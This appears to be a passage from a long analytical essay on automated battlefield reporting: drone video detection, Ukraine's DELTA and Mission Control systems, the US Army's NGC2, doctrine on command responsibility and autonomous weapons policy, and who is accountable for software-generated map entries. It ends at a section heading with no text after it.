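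Making the software more sensitive quickly adds work for the reviewer. Suppose a lower threshold raises the detection rate to 90 percent and the false-alarm rate to 10 percent. The reviewer then has 1,080 alerts to check, which takes six hours. Finding the 20 extra vehicles adds four and a half hours of review. That could be worthwhile before an attack but a poor use of an analyst's time on a quiet night.

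The length of a "scene" matters just as much. If the software checks one frame a second and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of frames, an hour of empty video produces 72 false alarms, which take 24 minutes to review at 20 seconds each. Thirty such feeds would need twelve people reviewing alerts full time. Units use Avengers, so either its false-alarm rate per frame is much lower than this or it groups repeated alerts about the same object.

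More video gives reviewers more work unless the software improves. In 2025 the ministry counted more than 50,000 streams a month from fixed-wing drones (*Over 50,000 video streams monthly*), and it says Avengers now processes more than 100,000 a month from drones of all kinds. The two counts may not cover the same drones, but if the number of streams doubles and each still produces as many alerts, the reviewers' work doubles too.

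CSIS found that people still did most of the classifying and logging. AI also helped by ranking feeds, putting fighting or large movements first and reconnaissance over nearly empty fields last. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it could delay finding well-hidden guns, which are most likely to be in fields that look empty.

### Decoys, camouflage and unfamiliar ground

A decoy is harder for the reviewer to recognize as a false detection than a bush. An inflatable tank is made to look like a tank, and the reviewer sees the same image as the software, so both are likely to make the same mistake. For decoys, the 5 percent in the example is therefore far too optimistic.

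Public sources mostly describe how well detectors handle decoys and camouflage, rather than measuring it. The CSIS report says in one place that AI on board drones counters decoys and camouflage, and in another that decoys and camouflage confuse both algorithms and human operators. Both could be true of different decoys, but the report gives no success rates. The ministry's article for Digital State UA says Avengers can detect camouflaged vehicles even in fog, snow or low light, but not how often it does so. In 2024 the ministry was still working on detecting targets that were camouflaged or hidden in dense woods, according to *The battlefield video analysis platform known as Vezha is now accessible*.

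Checking an object with a different kind of sensor can help more than looking at the same video again. CSIS describes a drone from the US company Skydio whose thermal camera can help an operator judge whether a vehicle has run recently. An apparent tank that is cold and never moves or transmits could be a decoy, although a real tank parked overnight may look the same.

In 2022 the Avengers team trained its first models on footage from fixed cameras beside major roads, where Russian columns were driving past. These models became much less useful after Russian forces left northern Ukraine. The new footage came from drones, with different angles, resolutions and object sizes, so the team had to build new datasets. It now prefers several small models, each for a particular kind of footage, to one large model.

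The team also tests for false positives on a separate set of images, which includes tanks in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. It therefore probably has at least some of the numbers missing from the ministry's announcements. In August 2026 the UK government announced in *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* that Britain would be the first foreign partner with access to the Avengers data. British researchers may soon be able to produce their own numbers, for example by measuring how detectors perform on a type of terrain or camouflage that was missing from the detectors' training.

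## Which reporting jobs automation removes, keeps and creates

A headquarters needs other reports besides sightings of enemy howitzers. Sensors can supply some of these other reports almost completely and some hardly at all.

### Ten reports and who can fill them in

| Report | What a machine can measure | What software has to infer | What only a person can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own position | Coordinates, speed, time | Where the soldiers are, from where their vehicles are | Why the unit has stopped |
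| Fuel | Level in the tank, rate of use | Hours left during the next task | Fuel in cans, or fuel the crew thinks is dirty |
| Ammunition | Rounds fired by a weapon with a counter | Rounds left | Loose rounds, grenades, swaps between crews |
| Equipment faults | Temperatures, pressures, fault codes | When a part will fail | Odd noises, improvised repairs |
| Drone sorties | Take-off, route, battery use | Whether the flight achieved anything | The task, and why it failed |
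| Enemy contact | An object's shape, heat or radio signal | What it is and whose it is | What the enemy seems to be trying to do |
| Damage assessment | Images before and after | Whether the target still works | What soldiers find when they reach it |
| Casualties | Pulse and movement, if soldiers wear sensors | Whether a silent sensor means a death | Who is hurt, how badly, what the medic has done |
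| Morale | Hours of sleep, perhaps | Tiredness | Whether soldiers trust their leaders |
| Intent | Nothing | A likely next move | The purpose, and the risks worth taking |

Fuel reporting is easier to automate than ammunition reporting. A fuel gauge measures what is left, so each new reading replaces the last one along with any error in it. For ammunition, software subtracts the rounds counted as fired from the starting load. If a tank starts with 40 rounds and fires 22, the system shows 18. If the crew then takes ten rounds from the next tank without recording it, both tanks' figures stay wrong until somebody counts the rounds.

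A drone can film a target after a strike, but assessing the damage is harder to automate. In the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), the transcript of a press briefing during an exercise in Colorado, Major General Patrick Ellis describes a drone doing this filming for the 4th Infantry Division. His soldiers had also spent a week training recognition software to label the old wrecks on the firing range as tanks. That suited practice fire missions, but damage assessment requires telling a wreck from a working tank. Some tanks that can no longer fight also look intact from above.

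A silent casualty sensor can mean either a death or a technical failure. Suppose 500 soldiers wear pulse sensors, and in one day five of them die while 3 percent of the other sensors fail or lose their radio connection. About 20 sensors then go silent, only a quarter of them because of a death, so someone has to call the platoon and ask.

Reporting intent is the hardest job to automate. A tracker can show a company moving south, but the company may be retreating or going round the enemy's flank. Software can do little more than pass on the captain's plan once the captain has stated it.

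### Two forms that Ukraine abolished

Ukraine's drone units used to log their activity on two forms, 5.31 and 5.32. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says in his ministry's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem* that a busy unit needed several hours to fill in the spreadsheets and send the data. The reports then had to be passed up the reporting chain.

Mission Control, DELTA's module for drone missions, replaced both forms. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine has deployed unified drone management system in two months* (2026) says the module launched on 23 January and had generated more than 150,000 reports by 6 March. All of Ukraine's corps were using it within two months. The ministry says everyone from a battalion to the General Staff can now see the same data at the same time.

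The ministry adds that a deployment like this typically takes years, but the module wasn't new. Militarnyi's *DELTA Update Will Allow to Plan UAV Crews' Missions* shows that DELTA users already had access to it in March 2025 and could use it to generate reports on a unit's activity. By then, more than 300 units had used it for over 200,000 missions, according to the ministry's Kateryna Chernohorenko. The two months in 2026 covered only the army-wide rollout and the abolition of the forms, but that is still quick for an army at war.

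The ministry's *Over 150,000 digital reports* promises commanders a real-time picture "without the need for manual reporting", but it also says each crew enters the drone type, route and mission. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war*, adds the launch location. So a person still types in much of the data, but only once, and software then does the relaying and compiling that people used to do.

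This also limits how current the picture is. The ministry says a dashboard is ready within minutes, but those minutes start when the crew enters the data. If a crew waits until the end of a 12-hour shift, the data on its first flight is already half a day old. Some drones could log their own type and route, though a cheap attack drone may not carry a satellite receiver. The crew would still have to record why it sent the drone.

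The ministry's later totals are hard to interpret. In July, Censor.NET's *Around 50,000 missions carried out weekly through drone management system, Fedorov says* gave figures of nearly 50,000 missions and more than 230,000 reports a week. In October, Ukrinform's *У Mission Control за вересень зафіксували понад 1,8 мільйона виконаних місій на фронті* (2026) relayed a ministry count of 1.8 million mission results for September, up from about 196,000 a month early in the year. RBC-Ukraine's *Зростання в 9 разів* lists totals by type up to 1 October, including almost 3.6 million reconnaissance missions and over 3 million strike missions. All types together come to about 8.7 million.

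At 50,000 missions a week, the 36 weeks since the launch would have produced only 1.8 million. The ministry therefore probably used "missions" in October for something closer to what it called "reports" in July. The ninefold growth shows that soldiers are entering far more records into the system, but not that they are flying nine times as many missions. Artillery units have also joined the system, and air defence and army aviation units are starting to.

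All of these figures come from the ministry, and Livingstone's article also relies mostly on officials. The announcements include how long the old forms took but not how long crews spend on the new entries. Timing those entries in one busy battalion would be better evidence of saved work than the totals.

### Points for confirmed strikes

Under Ukraine's ePoints scheme, drone units earn points for verified kills, and the best performers get priority access to new equipment. Deputy defence minister Yurii Myronenko told Livingstone that data from Mission Control flows into the ranking automatically, so crews don't have to file a separate claim.

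This gives crews a good reason to fill in the records. The old forms only made work for a unit, but recording a strike promptly can now help it get better drones.

Crews have less incentive to record a flight that missed, because doing so takes the same effort, earns no points for a kill and may make them look bad. In Ukrinform's *Fedorov explains how Mission Control system helps manage war*, the minister says that ePoints covers confirmed strikes, while Mission Control covers every flight and operator performance. Crews therefore enter data that their superiors use to judge them, as the American officers in Wong and Gerras's study did when they reported training.

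The lack of data on failed missions was a known gap early on. Ukrinform's *Mission Control system records more than 2,800 strikes per day* reports that Myronenko said at a briefing in February that the ministry could see all effective missions, more than 2,800 strikes a day, but also wanted to see the ineffective ones. Without data on failures, nobody can calculate a success rate, because 2,800 strikes might have come from 5,600 attempts or from 14,000.

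The gap also affects cost estimates. The ministry's *Mission Control data* calculates from the records that hitting one piece of Russian equipment cost $2,674 in June, and that each dollar spent on strikes caused nearly five dollars of Russian losses. If a drone costs $500 and one in five hits its target, each hit costs $2,500 on average. But if crews leave out half of their misses, the records show three drones per hit and a cost of $1,500.

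ArmyInform's *Mission Control system, non-price criteria, and uninterrupted supplies for the Armed Forces* (2026) reports that the ministry also uses Mission Control to assess munitions. The ministry could therefore end up buying more of whichever drone has the least honest crews. Verification doesn't solve this, because it can reject a false claim of a hit but can't find a flight that nobody recorded.

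These are predictions from the incentives, not documented cases. The October totals are somewhat reassuring because crews had recorded more reconnaissance missions than strike missions, so they weren't only entering kills. Strike missions also averaged about 12,000 a day, while the ministry said in the summer that DELTA was recording some 6,600 hits a day. Crews may now be recording many of their misses, or several records may describe the same strike.

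An easy check would be to compare the number of drones a unit has received with the number it has recorded as lost, used or still in stock. A unit with 300 drones unaccounted for has probably left some flights out of its reports.

### Fuel forecasts and the hour-long meeting

The US Army wants NGC2 to take over much of the logistics status report. In Olsen (2026), *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge*, an Army colonel who works on requirements for command systems says that instead of a spreadsheet, a commander might see, for example, that Bravo Company will need fuel in 18 hours at its current rate of use. The system would also recommend where to put the fuel in advance.

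Such a forecast divides the fuel left by the rate at which the company burns it. If the company has 9,000 litres and burns 500 an hour, it has 18 hours left. But if its commander has decided to attack at dawn and the vehicles then burn 900 litres an hour, the same fuel lasts only ten hours. The vehicles can measure the fuel they have, but the burn rate depends on a plan the commander may not have recorded anywhere. A supply sergeant who knows about the attack would make a better forecast by hand than software without that information.

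Olsen calls NGC2 a prototype and says early experiments show that forecasts help only when units' data are timely and reliable. He also says soldiers have to learn to interpret forecasts, not just look at dashboards. He thinks logistics is a good place to start with AI because the decisions are about supplies and not about killing. That seems right, although a company that runs out of fuel under fire may lose soldiers as a result.

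In Business Insider's *A US Army general says new command tech lets him ditch the …*, Ellis says he no longer needs the staff meeting because his artillery, supply and intelligence officers can all see each other's data. He says he can look at the screen and set his priorities, and once everyone agrees, they click save.

If officers spent most of that hour reading out numbers, this saves considerable time. But a division also uses meetings to change its plans. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a guide to division planning in large-scale combat, describes one meeting where subordinates refine the plan and another where the staff assesses how the battle has changed. Shared data can improve both discussions, but somebody still has to say that the plan isn't working. Clicking save also shows only that officers agreed to a sentence, not that they understood it the same way.

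Small Wars Journal describes how a division could hold fewer meetings when the fighting speeds up, but notes that it still has to answer to its higher headquarters and produce orders for its subordinate units.

### What the tests and audits measured

In July 2026 the 4th Infantry Division took NGC2 to the Mojave Desert for a ten-day exercise. The Army then announced that the system was ready to scale and that I Corps headquarters would be next. In the press release about the decision, *Army leaders* (U.S. Army, 2026), Ellis calls NGC2 "functional but not optimized".

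A DefenseScoop reporter spent four days at the exercise and spoke with dozens of soldiers, vendors and officials for *'Ready, but not done'* (2026). Soldiers in the field said the live location tracking and some of the AI applications were useful, but that hardware overheated, connections dropped fairly often and some applications didn't show all the data they needed. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. The soldiers' views fit the table quite well, since they liked automation best for reporting location, which machines can measure most directly.

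AFCEA's *The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control Is 'Ready,' Leader Says* reports figures that Ellis gave at a conference in August. One command post leader had seen 60 percent more fires, and the division took less than four minutes to process a target. Ellis says the leader didn't know exactly why the fires had increased, though Ellis credits better targeting and use of data. He may be right, but he gives no comparison with the same division using its old systems. The figures are also weak evidence of how hard the staff worked.

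The best independent source is *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by GAO, the office that investigates government spending for Congress. GAO praises the Army for collecting soldiers' feedback on NGC2 and changing the system in response. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but GAO found no detailed schedule for fielding NGC2 after fiscal year 2027 and no estimate of the whole effort's lifetime cost. Equipping the 4th Infantry Division alone costs over $1 billion.

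GAO also cites an Army test report on an exercise in January and February 2026. The testers judged the radios and satellite links resilient and effective, but said the exercise hadn't fully stressed them. They planned further tests of security weaknesses and of how the data layer performs over poor connections. Neither GAO's findings nor the test results it cites include a count of staff hours before and after NGC2, so Ellis's cancelled meeting remains one commander's account.

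The roll-out has gone ahead anyway. Lawrence (2026) reports in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* that III Armored Corps was the first formation to replace an older network with NGC2 under the Army's new fielding process. A month later, the commander in charge of fielding said the timing would depend on resources, according to Ceder (2026) in *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*.

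### The jobs that appear

People still have to manage tracks, as they long have on data links, by merging duplicates and settling disagreements about what an object is. Adding sensors produces more duplicates and more disagreements.

People also have to keep the data moving. By GAO's figures, about 89 percent of the $3.3 billion that the Army requested for NGC2 in fiscal year 2026 was for radios, satellite links, computers and similar equipment, and 11 percent was for the data and application layers. The equipment needs power, repairs and, in the desert, cooling. In Walker (2026), *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2*, Ellis says signal soldiers also need training to advise a commander on whether to use satellites or 5G on a given day, since each carries different risks.

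A data steward keeps the records consistent. In the desert exercise, the 4th Infantry Division had to absorb a battalion from another formation. When that happens, the steward has to make sure that the new battalion's vehicles appear under the right headquarters, that its officers can open the right layers, and that an entry such as "fuel 60" means the same thing in its records as in everyone else's. Without these checks, the division could add up accurate gauge readings and still get the wrong fuel total.

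Validators check what the software detects. The operators who publish objects in DELTA do this. Someone must also train the software, and the week spent on the wrecks in Colorado was part of that job.

The least visible job is watching for data that has stopped arriving. A clerk used to notice when a company failed to send its situation report, and would call the company. With automated data, a vehicle that stops transmitting may still appear on the map at its last reported position. Software can raise an alarm, and GAO says the Army expects the data layer to include tools that monitor performance and identify problems. A person still has to find out whether the radio has failed, the crew has switched it off or the vehicle has been destroyed.

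Contractors do some of this work for now. At the Colorado exercise, the Army's Joseph Welch described developers working overnight on soldiers' feedback. More than 60 companies contribute to NGC2, and having their engineers on hand at an exercise probably makes the system look easier to run than it would be in a war. The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that soldiers would run NGC2 largely on their own in the next test, which is a fairer way to measure how many people it needs.

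### Does the total workload fall?

Automation can increase or reduce the total hours spent on reporting, even if the software works perfectly. Suppose a battalion's four companies each spend two hours a day compiling reports and the battalion staff spends another four hours combining them, for a total of 12 hours. A new system removes all of this work, but crews now enter 150 records a day at two minutes each, which takes five hours. If the battalion also keeps one person on duty around the clock to watch the data, the total rises to 29 hours. If one person on duty at brigade can do this for four battalions, each battalion's share is six hours and its total falls to 11.

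The saving depends largely on how many units can share the new specialists. This favours large headquarters with good communications links, and may leave a cut-off battalion with the new work but no specialists to do it.

Making reports easier to file also encourages headquarters to ask for more of them. The July figures work out to four to five reports per mission in Mission Control. At two minutes each, 230,000 reports a week would take about 7,700 hours, or a full working week for more than 190 people. That is not much for an army of Ukraine's size, and the data may well be worth it. But a headquarters that adds a field to the entry screen won't notice the extra work, because the crews enter the data.

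The hours aren't interchangeable either. An hour of a drone crew's time near the front is worth more than an hour of a clerk's time 30 kilometres back, and the clerk can't necessarily become a network engineer. A fair count would therefore record who did the work and where, as well as how long it took.

### What junior officers no longer practise

Lieutenant Colonel Dana Lafarier, who commanded the artillery battalion in the Colorado exercise, said NGC2 lets soldiers think about their jobs instead of setting up and fixing old equipment. Much of the work that automation removes is not worth keeping. For example, copying drone flights into form 5.31 probably taught a young officer very little.

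Compiling situation reports can teach a junior officer to judge the figures in them. A lieutenant who calls three platoons every evening learns that one sergeant always asks for twice the ammunition he needs and that another never admits to being short. After a month of adding up fuel figures, the lieutenant also knows roughly how much a company burns on a road march and in a fight. When the commander asks why a figure has changed, the lieutenant has to find out. An officer who sees only the finished total gets much less of this practice and may not notice when a forecast is absurd.

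The US Army still teaches the spoken spot report, so it has kept the basic skill for when the network fails. Judging a forecast needs separate practice. A unit could have its lieutenants write down their own fuel estimates before they open the software's. This would take ten minutes a day and show the lieutenants and their commander which estimate was closer.

The Army could also test whether the skill is fading. It could give the same forecast, with a company's fuel use entered at half the true rate, to lieutenants from an NGC2 division and from a division with the old systems, then count how many in each group notice the error.

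## What doctrine says about responsibility for the picture and the decision

Doctrine, a force's official guidance on how it fights, makes commanders responsible for understanding the battle and deciding what to do, and makes their staffs responsible for keeping them informed. It is much less clear about who is responsible for a symbol that software put on the map.

### The commander's duty and the staff's

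The US Army's main manual on command is ADP 6-0, from 2019. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, the Army's announcement of the manual, defines command and control as a "properly designated commander" exercising authority over forces to accomplish a mission. Software can't be appointed as a commander. *ADRP 6-0 Mission Command (2012)*, a page on the manual and its predecessor from the commercial publisher The Lightning Press, lists understanding the situation, making decisions and directing action among the things commanders do with their staffs' support. So commanders can't leave understanding the situation entirely to their staffs.

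Commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. A brigade commander who lets a captain approve strikes, for example, is still responsible for giving the captain that power and for how the brigade uses it.

The staff collects information, checks it, makes recommendations and warns the commander when something important changes. An intelligence officer who notices that a symbol is two hours old should tell the commander without waiting to be asked.

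Hepworth and colleagues compare the principles of mission command in several Western armies and NATO, partly using other researchers' summaries. Mutual trust and shared understanding appear on the NATO, British, American and Australian lists. The British list also has unity of command and freedom of action, while NATO's has unity of effort and decentralised execution. Only the Australian list includes verification. Its absence from the other lists is surprising given how much data these armies take from machines, though their doctrine may cover checking elsewhere.

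Responsibility for the picture is divided among the correlation sites, the fusion centre and the commanders who limit manual entries. Modern displays divide it further because users can choose what to see. If a commander hides unconfirmed contacts to reduce clutter and then runs into one, the data layer is not at fault.

Written doctrine also lags behind the equipment. In the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'*, Richard Creed, the Army's doctrine director, says most of the past year's work on drones went into fielding them and learning to use them. He expects that experience to show what the doctrine should include. Learning from use before writing doctrine is sensible for tactics, but it means units may use automated reporting for some time before anyone writes down who is responsible for it.

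### Reporting a track, naming it and shooting at it

Air defence has unusually detailed rules for shared tracks, because several ships, aircraft and missile batteries often follow the same aircraft. On Link 16, one unit at a time normally has reporting responsibility for a track, usually the unit with the best position data. If a ship holds an aircraft at track quality 8 and a Patriot battery holds it at 12, the software automatically makes the battery the reporting unit, and the ship's system stops sending its own version of the track.

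The unit with the best position data on an aircraft may not have the best evidence of its identity. If a battery is reporting the track but only a ship has received a correct IFF reply, the ship has the better evidence. The ship can send a message about the disagreement. The operators try to settle it themselves, and if they can't, they take it to the track coordinator or the commander with identification authority.

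Identification authority is the power to decide whether a track is friendly, hostile or something else. In US joint doctrine, the commander of the whole force normally appoints an area air defence commander, whose plan sets the criteria for identification and how far down the chain of command that authority is delegated. The criteria may include IFF replies, speed and whether the aircraft is in an agreed corridor. A person has to approve the criteria, which software can then apply in a fraction of a second.

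Engagement authority, the power to order an attack, is separate from the authority to identify something as hostile. A radar crew may be allowed to label an aircraft hostile but not to fire at it.

| Question | Who normally decides | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports the track? | The systems on the link, automatically | Quality of the position |
| What is it? | The holder of identification authority | Agreed criteria and evidence |
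| Whose version stands if units disagree? | The operators, then a coordinator or higher commander | Both units' evidence |
| May anyone shoot? | The holder of engagement authority | Identity, rules of engagement and the situation |

Commanders also set a weapons control status, which changes how much a wrong label matters. Under "weapons tight", crews may fire only at aircraft identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything not identified as friendly. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

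Suppose there are 90 friendly and 10 hostile aircraft. The software labels two of the friendly aircraft hostile and leaves nine unknown. It labels eight of the hostile aircraft correctly and leaves two unknown. Under weapons tight, crews could fire at ten aircraft, two of them friendly. Under weapons free, they could fire at 21, 11 of them friendly. Rules of engagement and common sense would usually prevent some of those shots. But changing from weapons tight to weapons free puts more than five times as many friendly aircraft at risk with the same picture, so the commander who makes the change needs to know how many friendly aircraft the system is failing to identify.

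### What the autonomy directive covers

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force, but it doesn't define the appropriate level. It doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and a ship's defences against a wave of missiles might not work if it did.

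The directive is more specific about how to build and test the weapons. Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces receive them. Some defensive systems under an operator's supervision are exempt.

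Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, don't need this senior review either. The directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A weapon can therefore count as semi-autonomous even if the operator picked the target from a map that software filled in.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons, so it doesn't seem to cover a reconnaissance drone that detects vehicles or a program that only fuses the drone's detections with others. It does cover a missile battery that uses the resulting track.

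The directive may still apply to the map indirectly. It requires a weapon's data sources to be transparent and auditable to the relevant personnel, to a degree that fits the consequences of a mistaken attack. If a battery takes tracks from a shared data layer, that layer is arguably one of its data sources. A gateway that strips the record of where a track came from would then make the requirement hard to meet. But a programme office could argue that the battery's own displays and logs satisfy it.

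CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close the gap by treating the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. This makes sense for software that chooses targets but would be excessive for a program that merges two tracks of a fuel truck. A definition that covered all mapping software would probably overwhelm the officials who review weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions instead.

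The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to issue a new version of the directive within 90 days and to review the text every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published one, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide.

Congress may also put part of the policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require appropriate human judgement and would require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't specify what that judgement would involve. The bill would extend the requirement to using AI to plan attacks,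 which comes closer to covering the shared picture than a rule about weapons alone.

### Whether a live picture moves decisions down or up

A captain with the same map as the general can act without asking for information first. The general can also see what the captain is doing, and may be tempted to take over.

In his Modern War Institute article, Andreasen says Ukrainian practice delegates much of the authority to attack to the lowest level that can use it. The commander responsible for an area can hit a valid target with any available weapon. Higher commanders still set priorities, boundaries and restrictions, and they can watch and redirect the effort, but they don't have to relay every report. Andreasen recommends that armies decide who holds these powers before the fighting starts.

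American doctrine also supports the argument. The U.S. Army accepts that routes become impassable, supplies run down faster than expected and enemies do surprising things, and it wants subordinates to respond without waiting for a new plan. Jamming makes this more important, because a captain who needs permission and can't reach headquarters can't act. Hepworth and colleagues even see the growth of digital data moving armies towards decentralised command, because there is too much of it for a few people to handle.

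Ukraine's experience shows that a shared live picture and delegated authority can work together, but not that the picture caused the delegation. Ukrainian commanders had other reasons to delegate, including a long front and targets that moved within minutes.

Van Creveld's *Command in War* provides older evidence for the other side. It describes American company commanders in Vietnam who fought on the ground while their battalion commander circled overhead in a helicopter. The brigade commander might be circling above him, with the division commander higher still, and each wanted to know what was going on. The helicopters gave senior officers a live view decades before drones did, and some used it to supervise a single firefight. The account doesn't measure how often this happened or how many fights went worse because of it.

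Even with a live view, a general has time for only so many decisions. Suppose each decision takes three minutes, and 30 companies each ask for one an hour. The general can make only 20 decisions an hour, so the backlog grows by ten requests an hour. After three hours, 30 requests are waiting, and the next one will wait an hour and a half. Faster data doesn't shorten that wait, because the delay comes from the time the general takes to decide.

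A higher headquarters sometimes knows more than the unit that wants to fire. If a company wants to shell a wood just across its boundary, the brigade may know that a neighbouring unit has sent a patrol there. It is reasonable to make the company ask permission in that case, but let it decide for itself in the middle of its own area. Both headquarters could see the same wood and the same suspected tank on the map, while a rule about the boundary determines who may fire.

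The evidence better supports the view that live pictures make both habits easier and that commanders choose between them. Logs from command software could provide stronger evidence than Andreasen's visit or van Creveld's helicopter example, because they would show how often a division sends orders straight to a company.

### Giving a mission to a machine

A commander can give a captain a purpose and leave the method open, and could perhaps do the same with a robot, which Hepworth and colleagues call meaningful human command. They contrast it with meaningful human control, in which an operator watches a system closely enough to step in. They think constant supervision defeats much of the point of using an autonomous machine and may be impossible when the radio link fails.

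To see how far the idea goes, they list the principles of mission command and note whether each applies to machines, based on earlier work by Bunker.

| Principle | Applies to a machine? | What this could mean for an unmanned vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | It can pass tests for a defined task |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | It can calculate risks and stay within a limit |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | It can hold the same map, but may miss what matters about it |
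| Commander's intent | Yes and no | It can follow a stated purpose until events make the purpose ambiguous |
| Orders | Yes and no | Simple ones work better than broad ones |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | It can change the plan, but may go beyond what the commander wanted |
| Mutual trust | No | A commander can have confidence in it, but it can't trust the commander |

The "yes" for risk acceptance overstates what a vehicle can do. A vehicle can calculate a 10 percent chance of enemy detection and compare it with a limit, but the commander accepts the risk by setting that limit. Accepting a risk in the military sense also means answering for the result, which a vehicle can't do.

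Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional unmanned vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle reports this and that the casualty is stable, but the message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the news arrives.

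A human driver might well have done the same, and waiting beside the tree could have killed the soldier. But the story also shows how much delegation relies on automated reporting. The vehicle took the detour partly because its sensors showed that the casualty was stable. If a pulse sensor had slipped and kept sending its last good reading, the same reasoning could have led to the wrong choice, and nobody would have been able to correct it. The vehicle is fictional, so its success isn't evidence that a real one would choose well.

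Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), mostly from the same US Army laboratory as the earlier paper on repetition in headquarters, start from the methods commanders already use to control people. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back brief, they explain how they plan to carry out the mission, including the risks and timing. The commander can correct misunderstandings before anyone moves. During the operation, the shared picture helps the commander see whether events match the plan.

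They cite the battle of Nasiriyah in 2003, when an American A-10 aircraft attacked US Marines by mistake, to illustrate what can happen when units rely on radio without briefing each other face to face. The example supports their point about understanding, though one battle can't show how much difference a briefing would have made.

A machine could also give a back brief, as the fictional vehicle does before it leaves. But software can repeat an order accurately and still apply it badly, so the commander would learn more from asking the machine what it would do if the bridge were down or the casualty's pulse disappeared.

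Madison and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people needed in a headquarters, and suggest that this would make human control easier to trace. It probably would, because an investigator would have fewer people to interview, but there would also be fewer people to notice a mistake. Madison and colleagues want designers to compensate with displays that show what the AI is doing and how its behaviour has changed. Their proposed display, OpsVision, would combine virtual and real surroundings. They present it as a possible path rather than a tested system.

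In both papers, a human commander remains responsible. Madison and colleagues also repeat a useful standard from the debate about autonomous weapons, that someone who presses a button because a computer suggested it, without understanding why, doesn't have meaningful control. By that standard, an officer who clears hundreds of machine labels an hour may not have much control.

### Who answers for an entry nobody wrote

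In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes how responsibility works when the sources are human. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio calls suggested the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

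He didn't blame the snipers, although their report contributed to the mistake. He could still ask them afterwards what they had seen. He now thinks that software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have helped, but he opposes letting it make the decision.

Suppose instead that detection software labels a friendly truck as an enemy rocket launcher. A staff officer has switched off human validation for the night because the queue was too long, so the label goes straight to the map. A battalion commander sees it and orders artillery to fire. The drone crew flew where they were told, and the developer had said that the software sometimes makes this mistake. Several people made choices that led to the attack, although none of them wrote the false entry.

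The ordinary principles of command can assign much of the responsibility here. The battalion commander answers for the decision to fire and for whatever checking there was time to do. The staff officer answers for switching off validation, and so does the superior who allowed staff officers to do that. If the developer or the testers hid the error rate, they answer for that. The software can't be held responsible, and the people who relied on its entry are still responsible for doing so.

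Current rules assign responsibility to humans in general terms but don't address the picture specifically. Under the American ethical principles reproduced in Directive 3000.09, personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. The Cove, an Australian Army professional site, quotes NATO's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply" and Britain's requirement for "appropriate human oversight". None of these phrases specifies whether the staff officer, the battalion commander or the testers bear the main responsibility.

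The 2026 presidential memorandum doesn't settle who is responsible for the picture either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. But the memorandum's explicit accountability clause concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, while a separate passage calls for reliable, tested systems. A commander could therefore meet every duty in the accountability clause even if a truck were wrongly marked as a rocket launcher.

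Hepworth and colleagues would hold the whole unit of people and machines accountable, using the controls and norms that armies already have. They are right that a chain of human decisions always leads to a system's use. A unit can also correct problems that no individual could fix, such as too few reviewers. But holding the unit accountable could let each person blame someone else, so an army would still have to name who approved the software's settings and who could turn off the checks.

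Investigations of mistaken attacks have often looked beyond the person who fired. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 and killed 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 of its personnel without bringing criminal charges. After the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet in 2024, Navy investigators faulted the captain's decision as well as training and teamwork.

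To do the same for the truck, investigators would need to know which version of the software labelled it, what threshold the software used, who switched off validation and what the battalion commander's screen showed. A DELTA record would at least show who reported the object. If an unreviewed entry lists only "system" as its source, investigators may find it easiest to blame the battalion commander, whose name is on the order to fire.

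## How friendly aircraft came to be tracked as threats

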